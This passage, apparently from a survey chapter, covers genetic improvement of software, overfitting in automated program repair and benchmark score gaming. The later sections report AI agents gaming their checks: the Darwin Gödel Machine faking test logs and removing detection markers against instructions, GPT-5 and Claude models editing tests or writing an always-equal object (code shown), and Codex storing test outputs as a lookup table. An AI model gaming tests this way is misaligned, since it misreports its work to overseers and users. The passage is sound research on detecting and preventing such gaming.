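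A different kind of edit can also restart the gains. Genetic Improvement of Software, a website that collects the field's workshop papers, includes a 2023 experiment by Langdon and Bradley Alexander on two programs for handling map locations, one from Google and one from Uber. An earlier search had edited the compiler's intermediate code and reduced the number of executed instructions by up to 2%. A search with a newer tool, Magpie, reduced it by up to 15%. People had supplied the new tool, as with the autotuners.

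Some gains disappear in a harder test. GEVO sped up a simulation of coronavirus infection in the lung by removing the check that stops the program from reading beyond the edge of its grid. The modified program passed its tests on a 100 by 100 grid but crashed on a 2,500 by 2,500 grid. Liou, Awan and colleagues fixed the crash by manually surrounding the grid with zeros, which left a speedup of 14%, down from 20%.

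### Most edits change nothing

Random changes to a program often don't break it. Petke and colleagues describe an experiment by Schulte and others, who made 200 single-edit variants of each of 22 small C programs and found that 36.8% of the variants still passed every test. Edits that leave a program passing all its tests are called neutral mutations. By accepting only neutral mutations, Schulte's group could move up to 250 steps from the original program without failing a test.

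The number of random edits it takes to make a program fail a test varies a lot between programs. In *Exploring Fitness and Edit Distance of Mutated Python Programs*, Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues added random edits to three small programs until a test failed. This took about nine edits on average for a simple calculator and fewer than three for each of the other two. In one of the calculator's 100 runs, all the tests still passed after 50 edits.

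Neutral edits help the search reach versions of a program from which a useful edit is possible. For most of a set of small buggy programs, Schulte's group found a neutral variant that fixed a bug the tests had missed. But a neutral edit takes as long to test as a useful one and gives no sign of which edit to try next. In one survey of an image-processing program, 95% of single edits produced a program that ran. Of the edits that ran, 62% left the output unchanged, and fewer than 1% of those with unchanged output made the program faster.

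Edits that help individually can also interfere with each other. Petke and colleagues report that Bruce and others tested about 28,000 edits for energy savings. Only 1.36% saved energy, by 34% on average. When they tested pairs of the successful edits, 12% of the pairs saved more than the sum of the two edits' separate savings, but 38.5% saved less than the better edit did alone. So the total gain from many improvements may be much smaller than the sum of their individual gains.

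Many edits are neutral partly because their effects disappear before they reach the output. Suppose an edit deep inside a program changes an intermediate value from 7 to 9. If the next step only checks whether the value is above 5, it gives the same answer as before, and nothing later in the program changes. Langdon calls this failed disruption propagation. A deterministic step can discard information but can't create it, so an edit's effect is more likely to be lost when there are more steps between the edit and the output.

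In a 2024 paper listed by Genetic Improvement of Software, Langdon and David Clark measured how changes to a large image-processing program written in C affected its output. More than 53% of their variants compiled and gave output identical to the original's. Almost no change more than 30 nested function calls deep affected the output, even when it altered intermediate data. A search guided by tests cannot distinguish a good change from a bad one if neither affects the output.

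Evolution can make the problem worse. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon 2017) evolved programs from scratch to compute a function of six true-or-false inputs. Each program was a tree of logical operations, and crossover swapped random branches between trees. In a typical run, all 500 programs had a perfect score by generation 312, but they kept growing, many to hundreds of thousands of operations. Only about 500 operations in each program affected its answer.

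The rest was useless code, which crossover can change without harm. For example, if one input to an AND is always false, the output is false whatever is in the branch that feeds the other input, so crossover can replace that whole branch. A program with a lot of such code is more likely to have children that still work, so large programs take over. In the 500 generations after that point, 99.6% of children differed from their parents only in code that could not affect the result. This protects a finished program, but it would also block most improvements to an unfinished one.

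### Up to a million generations

The logic task had only 65 possible scores, so evolution soon ran out of improvements to find. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) chose a problem on which scores could keep improving. They were inspired by Richard Lenski's experiment, in which bacteria were still adapting after more than 70,000 generations.

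The programs had to approximate the polynomial x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points, using only arithmetic, the input x and some fixed constants. Fitness was the average error, which can shrink almost indefinitely. With populations of 500, all six runs kept finding improvements until they ran out of memory:

| Generations | Improvements | Final average error |
|---|---|---|
| 27,713 | 5,852 | 0.00014 |
| 111,582 | 3,545 | 0.00054 |
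| 35,783 | 3,484 | 0.00031 |
| 43,356 | 929 | 0.018 |
| 23,937 | 757 | 0.034 |
| 103,953 | 664 | 0.0018 |

Runs with more improvements usually ended with smaller errors, but the number of improvements doesn't reliably predict the error. The run with 664 improvements finished with a tenth of the error of the run with 929. The run with 757 ended with an average error of 0.034, not much better than the 0.046 of a program that ignores x and always returns the same well-chosen number.

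Most individual improvements were tiny. One run with a population of 4,000 found 2,139 of them and reached an error of 0.000064. If the error had started at 0.046 and every improvement had cut it by the same percentage, each cut would have been about 0.3%, and the first half of the improvements would have removed 96% of the error. The gains probably shrank faster than that, since Langdon and Banzhaf describe the steps as increasingly small. Improvements also became less frequent.

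Whether this counts as running out of improvements depends on the scale used to measure them. The later improvements are no use to someone who only needs the answer to within 0.01, but someone who counts correct digits might value a late halving of the error as much as an early one. Reports that a system "keeps improving" need to specify which scale they use.

More generations did not make up for a small population. Langdon and Banzhaf ran 11 populations of 48 programs for up to a million generations each, and seven never did meaningfully better than a constant. In such small populations, all the programs often had the same fitness, so selection could not favor better ones.

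The polynomial equals x³ − x multiplied by itself, so a program tree of 15 nodes (operations and inputs) can compute it exactly. Evolution built trees of up to 400 million nodes, and nearly every run still had a measurable error at the end. A search that looks for small improvements to its current programs may never find the exact solution, even though that solution was reachable.

Growth on that scale also makes each generation slower, because the computer has to run and recombine larger programs. Langdon and Banzhaf could reach a million generations only because they had rewritten the software to use modern processors better. They later made the software several times faster again, without help from the evolving programs. In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (2022), where programs passed 2 billion instructions, they concluded that innovation continued but was limited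 by the programs' depth. As in the image-processing program, changes deep in a tree rarely affected the output.

Depth in that sense is a feature of trees, so *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026) used programs that are plain sequences of instructions, evolved to predict a chaotic series of numbers. After up to 100,000 generations, with programs of up to 4 million instructions, the runs were typically still producing hundreds of improvements in their later stages. This is good evidence that evolution need not stop, but weaker evidence that the gains remain worthwhile, because hundreds of late improvements in the polynomial experiments could amount to very little. The long, successful programs had again become robust to crossover and mutation, which leaves fewer changes that could improve them.

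### When a language model proposes the edits

Random edits are made without regard to the code's purpose. In 2023 Sungmin Kang and Shin Yoo proposed using a language model to generate edits suited to the goal, such as saving time or memory. *Satori-SWE* (2025) uses a model this way to fix software problems, because random changes to a patch often break it, for example by referring to variables that don't exist. The model takes earlier patches as input and writes new ones, and the rest of the loop stays much the same.

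Early results were wasteful in a different way. In *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement*, Even-Mendoza, Brownlee and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,232 edits that three models had proposed for five Java projects. Their automatic classifier labelled 2,711 of them (84%) "no change", but that figure is rough because the classifier agreed with human labels only 66% of the time on new data. About 37% of the suggestions contained no code at all, though newer models would surely do better on this.

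A harder problem is that a model may keep proposing the same things. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to change a small program that controlled an agent moving around a grid, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, good or bad, so any lack of variety came from the model and not from selection. When they compared the programs' structure, they ignored details such as whether the agent turned left or right.

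They ran 150 of these chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 different wordings of the instruction. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct structures in 300 steps, so more than 93% of its changes led back to a structure it had already used. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. An ordinary random operator, which replaces part of the program with randomly generated code, produced about 143 structures from the same starting points.

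The instruction's wording mattered a great deal. Asking for "exploratory modifications" gave 140 structures on average, about as many as the random operator, while asking for "a small mutation" gave fewer than two. Results also varied by model, from as few as one structure for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on. These comparisons used one chain per model and instruction, and the problem may be smaller now that stronger models have appeared. More variety also isn't necessarily more useful, since many of the random operator's new structures may have been worthless.

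Still, a search would level off early if it drew on a narrow range of proposals. In *From Failing to Passing* (2026), a model evolved written rules for improving the prompts given to code-writing models. Scores on both benchmarks rose for about five generations and then leveled off. The paper suggests that further gains might require more random mutations or many more generations. Even-Mendoza and colleagues likewise expect the best results from combining language models, which supply edits that make sense, with random mutation, which supplies edits that a model would not propose.

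## How often are automated repairs wrong although they pass the tests?

Program searches depend on tests to reject bad changes, but tests can miss them. For example, GEVO produced a faster lung simulation that crashed on a larger grid. The best evidence on how often tests miss bad changes comes from bug repair, because researchers can usually compare the automated fix with the developers' own.

### How a wrong patch passes

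GenProg, the repair system from the greatest-common-divisor example, looks for suspect lines among those that run in failing tests, generates patches for them and runs the tests on each patched program. It reuses code from the same program because an operation coded incorrectly in one place is often coded correctly elsewhere. A simpler tool, TrpAutoRepair, tries single random edits and drops each one at the first test it fails.

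In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues give an example from a beginners' programming class. Students had to write a function that returns the median of three numbers. One student's attempt, translated from C into Python, was:

```
def med(a, b, c):
    if a == b or a == c or b < a < c or c < a < b:
        return a
    if b == c or a < b < c or c < b < a:
        return b
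    if a < c < b:
        return c
```

The student forgot the case where b < c < a, so the function returns nothing for `med(2, 0, 1)`. That was the only one of six tests it failed. Given the program and these tests, GenProg produced this patch:

```
def med(a, b, c):
    if a == b or a == c or c < a < b:
        return a
    if b < a:
        return c
    if b == c or a < b < c or c < b < a:
        return b
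    if a < c < b:
        return c
```

The patched function passes all six tests, but it now returns c whenever b is less than a. Only one of the six tests, `med(2, 0, 1)`, has b less than a, and c is the correct answer there. The patched function also returns 8 for `med(6, 2, 8)` and 2 for `med(8, 6, 2)`, although the median is 6 in both cases. On seven other tests written by the instructor, the student's version fails one and the patched version fails two.

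With a different random seed, GenProg found a patch that returns c only when no other condition applies, which is correct for every input. Both patches are plausible because they pass all six tests, so the search has no basis for selecting the correct one.

### GenProg's 55 repairs

GenProg's best-known result was the repair of 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 bugs, they found that none of the patches made the program produce the outputs the tests required. Some of the test scripts had checked only whether the program exited with code 0, which normally signals success, and had ignored its output.

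That left 18 bugs with plausible patches. Qi and colleagues checked these patches, wrote new tests to expose the faulty ones, and found a correct patch for only 2 of the 105 bugs. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, either removing some code or inserting a statement that exits early. Removing a buggy feature may be enough to pass tests that barely use it. Some of the plausible patches removed useful functions or created new security holes.

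Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove or bypass code. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, so GenProg's more elaborate search had done no better than deletion. They also checked 11 bugs from two papers on the original version of GenProg. That version had correctly repaired only two of them, both in example programs of fewer than 30 lines.

In 36 of the 105 cases, the developers had deliberately changed what the program did, so there was no bug to fix. Leaving those cases out would raise GenProg's success rate to 3% at most.

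Stronger tests prevented wrong repairs but did not lead to correct ones. When Qi and colleagues reran the failed cases with corrected scripts and tests that exposed the bad patches, GenProg produced no patches. One possible reason is that few correct patches were among those it could generate. Another tool, SPR, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have generated only 3 of those patches. The fitness function also gave the search little guidance. Most of the bugs came with a single failing test, so a patch either passed everything or scored no better than the original program.

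### Checking patches with independent tests

Judging patches by hand takes expertise and leaves room for bias, so Smith and colleagues judged them with a second set of tests. They collected 998 buggy programs that students had submitted for six assignments. The instructor's solutions to these assignments were 13 to 24 lines long. The instructor had written tests from each assignment's requirements, and Smith and colleagues automatically generated a second set to exercise every branch of the instructor's solution. They gave the repair tools only the instructor's tests and used the generated ones to judge the results.

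GenProg found a plausible patch for about 60% of the programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. Its median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests, as did TrpAutoRepair's. When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break something than to fix the program.

The students had worked under similar conditions. After each submission, an automatic grader reported how many of the instructor's tests the program had passed, without revealing the tests, and the students could revise and resubmit. Their final programs overfitted too, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' results on the held-out tests and the tools' results. So hiding the tests does not prevent people from overfitting if they can still see the score. But these students were beginners, and experienced programmers may well do better.

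Student exercises are also much simpler than real software. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (2020), Motwani, Soto and colleagues ran four repair tools on 357 bugs from five Java projects. For 71 of the bugs that at least one tool could patch, they built thorough independent tests, using the developers' repaired version to determine the expected results.

| Tool | Source of its patches | Bugs patched, of 357 | Patches passing all independent tests |
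|---|---|---|---|
| Par | 12 templates based on developers' fixes | 38 | 13.8% |
| TrpAutoRepair | one random edit | 44 | 19.5% |
| GenProg | evolved combinations of edits | 49 | 24.3% |
| SimFix | similar code in the project, adapted using common developer edits | 68 | 46.1% |

The average patched program passed about 96% of the independent tests, but the unpatched programs had passed 98.3%. Even when Motwani and colleagues took each tool's best patch for each bug, 65% of the patches did not improve the program, and 28.5% broke more than they fixed. The true error rate may be higher, because a patch can pass both sets of tests and still be wrong on a case that neither covers.

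### Language models overfit too

Language models might overfit less than GenProg, which edits code without any information about what the code is for. Researchers have mostly tested the models on SWE-bench, which takes bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the project. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked.

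Since the official tests are hidden, many repair systems write their own tests from the bug report and use them to choose or improve patches. Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, measured how well such tests work on 449 tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated test (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33.0%).

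The generated tests were still useful for filtering patches. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half of the repair system's patches passed the hidden tests, but the share rose to 78% among patches that had passed the generated test.

The tests were less reliable when the model used them to revise its work. Ahmed and Shinnar took the 220 tasks on which Claude's patch had failed the generated test and let Claude revise the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. Another 22 patches then passed the generated test, but about two-thirds of them failed the hidden tests, and the net gain was four solved tasks. In one case the model called a text-replacement function three times in a row just to pass the test. Even when the model could not see the generated test, more than half of the revised patches failed the hidden tests.

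Both models are old, and current ones program much better. The hidden tests aren't fully reliable either. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Some of the patches that Ahmed and Shinnar counted as overfitted may therefore have been correct.

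### Would the developers accept the patches?

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, meaning added to the official code, and accepted only 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR found that the maintainers would merge only about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

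Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers turned down others because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the patches contained hidden faults. The models also had no chance to revise their patches after the first review, as a human contributor could have. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since overtaken.

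METR also gave the maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the hidden tests. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task. This suggests that overly strict tests are less common than OpenAI's audit implies, but OpenAI had chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing, and those are more likely to have such tests.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility, partly because models have been trained on the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

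*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of that benchmark, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The most relevant flaw here is a test that checks too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and AI agents supervised by humans did so in 4.1%. These are shares of tasks on which a wrong patch could pass. The share of passing patches that are wrong may be higher or lower.

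Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published score should come with the results of such audits. OpenAI has not released its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot exclude the flawed tasks and recalculate old scores. This also affects research on coding agents that rewrite their own code, since some researchers select agents by their SWE-bench scores.

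More recent models still miss requirements that a good developer would infer. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain and wrote criteria for whether a patch is fit to merge. Some criteria require the patch to fix not only the fault described in a bug report but also the same fault in related code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, which is a weighted score across the criteria, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Cognition sells its own coding agent. Reviewers also kept finding overlooked edge cases in the human solutions that the projects had already merged.

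### Which safeguards helped

Evidence is mixed on whether better test coverage leads to better repairs. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, tools produced better patches when given all of the instructor's tests than when given only a quarter of them. On real Java programs, Motwani and colleagues found that larger test sets helped only very slightly, and that higher coverage was associated with slightly worse patches. One possible reason is that coverage measures which lines the tests run, and a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. The six median tests were designed to cover every branch of the instructor's solution, but they missed three of the six possible orderings of three different numbers.

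Automatically generated tests are good at catching bad patches, but they can be poor guides for a search. When Smith and colleagues had the tools work from the generated tests instead of the instructor's, the patches did much worse on the instructor's tests than the earlier patches had done on the generated ones. Held-out tests show whether a patch overfits, but only as long as the search doesn't use their results. If a loop keeps choosing the versions that do best on held-out tests, those tests become part of its fitness function.

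Smith and colleagues found that removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches made no difference to how well the patches did on the held-out tests. They also tried running several patches for the same bug and using the most common answer, but this brought almost no benefit because the patches tended to have the same errors.

Drawing on fixes by human developers seems to have helped more. Prophet, which used past human patches to predict which candidates were right, correctly repaired 14 of 105 bugs, while GenProg had correctly repaired 2 of the same bugs. SimFix, which also uses patterns from developers' changes, did best in Motwani and colleagues' comparison. But Par did worst, and its templates also came from developers' fixes.

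### What happens after twenty changes

An improvement loop builds each change on the ones it has already accepted, so hidden faults can accumulate. If each accepted change has a probability q of containing one, the chance that n changes are all sound is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each change has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that twenty changes are all sound is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The 10% is an illustration, but most of the error rates measured in these experiments were higher. The last row of the table uses roughly the rate that Ahmed and Shinnar found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patches.

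| Chance of a hidden fault per change | All sound after 5 changes | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 22% | 29% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

The formula assumes that faults are independent, so that one change being sound doesn't make the next any more likely to be sound. In practice, the changes are usually checked with the same tests, and a gap in those tests can let the same kind of fault through repeatedly. In the extreme case, either all twenty changes would be faulty or none would. The chance that all are sound would then be 90%, although the average number of faulty changes would still be two.

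If a loop accepts a faulty change to the code that runs its tests, later bad changes are more likely to get through. This would not alter the 12%, which is the share of runs with no faults, but the other 88% of runs would contain more faults on average.

The calculation also leaves out later testing. Suppose that each new round exposes a fifth of the faults still hidden in earlier changes, and that the loop repairs them without adding new ones. After twenty changes, the chance that the program is sound is then about 60% instead of 12%. It stays near 60% however long the loop runs, because most of the remaining faults are in recent changes. Later testing has to add something new, such as larger inputs or reports from users, because the faulty changes have already passed the existing tests.

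A program doesn't have to be free of faults for the next improvement to work. Most large programs contain undiscovered bugs, and developers still improve them. A fault is more dangerous to a self-improving system when it is in the part that proposes or judges changes.

The share of accepted patches that are wrong may also rise as improvements get harder to find. If one in 1,000 proposed patches is correct and one in 10,000 is wrong but passes the tests, about 9% of accepted patches are wrong. If correct patches become ten times rarer while the tests stay the same, half of accepted patches are wrong.

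Ahmed and Shinnar's results fit this pattern. Among Claude's first attempts that passed the generated test, 22% failed the hidden tests, compared with about two-thirds of the 22 patches that passed only after revision. That sample is small, and revising the patches in response to the test may have caused part of the increase. Still, a loop that has used up its easy improvements may need better tests just to keep the share of false improvements from rising.

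## How do automated improvers game their scores?

*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that overfitting is always possible because tests specify only part of what a program should do. In fitness-function gaming, the search exploits the measurement itself, such as the files, timers and scripts that produce the score, so a program can score well without giving correct answers even on the tests. A program that has memorized the test answers is an example of both problems.

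### Empty lists and deleted answers

GenProg produced some of the clearest early cases. Weimer (2013), one of its developers, described several in a keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of trusted answers. GenProg's version deleted the file and output nothing, so there was no difference to detect.

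Other evolved programs slept forever, because the check for infinite loops measured processor time, and a sleeping program uses almost none. In one case, two test scripts interpreted a program's exit status differently, so a version that always crashed counted as a success.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) retell three of these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. They add that once one program had deleted the trusted answers, the other programs in the population got perfect scores too. They cite Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, for this story, but it isn't in that paper, so Weimer's talk is the better source. The paper mentions only that the variants ran inside a virtual machine, because randomly altered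 code could do anything to the computer.

In an experiment by Feldt (1998), evolved programs controlled the brakes that stop a landing aircraft. Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, report that the search found nearly perfect solutions suspiciously quickly. The programs braked so hard that the simulated force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing.

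Such exploits can be useful because they expose bugs in the scorer. Lehman and colleagues picked the best of 90 submissions, so their collection doesn't show how common gaming is.

### Fake speed-ups and missing markers

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write faster GPU kernels. Some of its reported speed-ups came from flaws in the evaluation. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), from the same company, then introduced a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), they showed that kernels could pass the checks in KernelBench, the standard test set, with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some of these kernels did so by storing the correct outputs for particular inputs.

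*Kevin* (2025) describes another flaw in KernelBench. The scoring script ran the reference program first, so the tested kernel could reuse memory that still held the reference answer. A kernel that computed only part of the answer passed, because the rest was already there. Running the tested kernel first solved the problem.

Sakana AI also found gaming in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent sometimes faked a log of passing tests that it had never run. It later read the log and treated the result as real.

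In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues asked their system to stop its language model from faking tool use. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in text written by the model, the model was faking. Each version of the agent could earn up to one point for avoiding fakes and another for using tools consistently. In a run of 150 rounds, the highest score without cheating was 1.67. Another version scored a perfect 2 after two changes, but it had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the scorer could no longer detect fakes.

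Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring functions from the agent, and they saw more gaming when the functions were visible. But the agent could still edit the markers, which were in its own code. The researchers caught the trick because the system records every change. A loop that used only scores would have ranked the gamed version first.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

To measure how often models game tests, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of tasks with no honest way to pass. They took ordinary programming tasks and changed the tests to conflict with the written description. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. They made two versions of each task, one with a single expected result changed and one with an added test that contradicts an existing one.

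The models could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to leave the tests unchanged and to stop and report any test that conflicted with the description. A model that passed had therefore broken its instructions.

On 349 tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions in which one test's expected result had been changed and 54% of those with contradictory tests. The 54% is stronger evidence of gaming, because a model might take a single changed test as a sign of what the user wants but can't read two contradictory tests that way. On shorter, self-contained problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the versions with one changed result.

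Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as counting how often a test had called a function and changing the answer on a later call. In one case, GPT-5 replaced a piece of text with an object that claimed to equal any text. A simplified version looks like this:

```
class Code:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

Python uses `__eq__` to decide whether two objects are equal. Here `Code() == "a"` and `Code() == "b"` are both true, so two contradictory tests can both pass.

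More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut can require a good understanding of the code.

Cheating rates can depend heavily on the instructions. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under strict ones. On SWE-bench, stricter instructions lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Several newer generations have replaced all of these models, so the figures are better evidence of what affects gaming than of how common it is now.

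### Visible and hidden tests

*ImpossibleBench* measures what models do when they can't succeed honestly. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that models can do honestly in *SpecBench*. It has 30 tasks, from a program that reads a common data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent works with a written specification and visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together. They add no new requirements, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure of gaming is

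gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

In one task, agents build a database. The visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Gaps were larger on tasks with longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

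Stronger models had smaller gaps, the reverse of the general trend in *ImpossibleBench*. This is probably because stronger models can do the real task more often, but when the task is impossible, the same skill helps them get around the tests.

Deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had written features that worked separately but failed together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but most of it is better described as overfitting, or simply as difficulty with large programs.

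### Why more search can make it worse

In one of the rare exploits, a flawed score led a search to select a lookup table over a genuine C compiler. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was working on the compiler inside a loop that kept the version with the best visible score. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. For another version, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, so a genuine compiler would have had to pass more than 97% of the visible tests to replace it.

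Any search that keeps the highest score selects partly for errors in the score. Suppose the real gains from candidate changes and the errors in measuring them both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. On average, half of the winner's measured gain is error, however many candidates there are. Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring, which gives it a measured gain of 50% and no real gain. The table shows the winner's average gain in each case.

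| Candidates tried | Ordinary error: measured gain | Ordinary error: real gain | With exploits: measured gain | With exploits: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 2.3% | 33.3% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 5.4% | 2.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A longer search increases the real gain when scores contain only ordinary error, although it also exaggerates the measured gain. When some candidates exploit the scoring, the measured gain keeps rising with a longer search while the real gain eventually falls to nothing. If each candidate has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being an exploit, the chance of finding at least one among n candidates is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% for 10 candidates and 63% for 1,000. Measuring the winner again would reveal ordinary error, because luck rarely repeats, but it wouldn't reveal an exploit, which would work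 again.

An earlier study in an appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper found a similar pattern. Agents tuned GPU kernels to run faster in isolation, and the researchers then tested whether the kernels sped up the training of a whole AI model. The share of tasks with a faster kernel exceeded the share with faster training by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100. Some of this difference may not be gaming. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 1% of training time would shorten training by only 0.5%, which could easily be lost in measurement noise. In the main *SpecBench* experiments, longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings they widened it.

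### What the remedies cost

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating in *ImpossibleBench* to almost zero. It also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because the models could no longer use the tests as a guide. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored those scores and worked well against cheating by models that mainly edited tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1. It did not stop models from writing code that recognized a particular test.

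Giving models feedback has a similar trade-off. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, the average success rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the contradictory versions rose from 33% to 38%.

Giving models a way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss in performance on solvable tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Someone also has to handle every task a model flags, which slows down a loop designed to run unattended.

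AI reviewers are faster but less reliable. They caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In the kernel study, asking agents to review their own progress whenever the score improved reduced suspected gaming from 79% to 59% of cases. On a set of algorithm problems, the same method increased suspected gaming from 44% to 65%.

Adding visible tests also had mixed results. In *SpecBench*, tests that combined features reduced the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points.

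Reviewing only the highest-scoring programs takes less work. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared new kernels with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest archived kernel that had passed the correctness checks. If it had gamed the score or merely called PyTorch's standard functions, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. This avoids reviewing the whole archive, but a loop that builds on each round's best program needs a new review every round.

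Another option is to put the scorer where the improver can't change it. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later kernel benchmark, did this after agents had hidden work from the timer and reused stored results. Its protected environment checks, among other things, whether important functions have changed during a run. Weimer suggested the simpler precaution of checking beforehand whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes would pass.

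A protected scorer needs continuing human work, because people have to fix each new flaw that the agents find. It is also a part of the system that doesn't improve itself. Weimer wrote that a repair is only as good as the technique or the tests, whichever is worse. If that is right, a better search won't produce better repairs once the tests are the weaker of the two.

Formal proof is the strictest remedy for gaming. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Sakana AI considered this impractical and tested changes on coding benchmarks instead, which is much faster but open to gaming.

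A narrower proof, that a new kernel always gives the same output as the old one, may be more practical. It would rule out stored answers and unfinished calculations, but showing that the kernel is faster would still require a timer. A proof also covers only what the specification requires. GenProg's sorting program, which returns an empty list, provably satisfies the requirement that its output be in order.

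### Slower progress or misleading scores?

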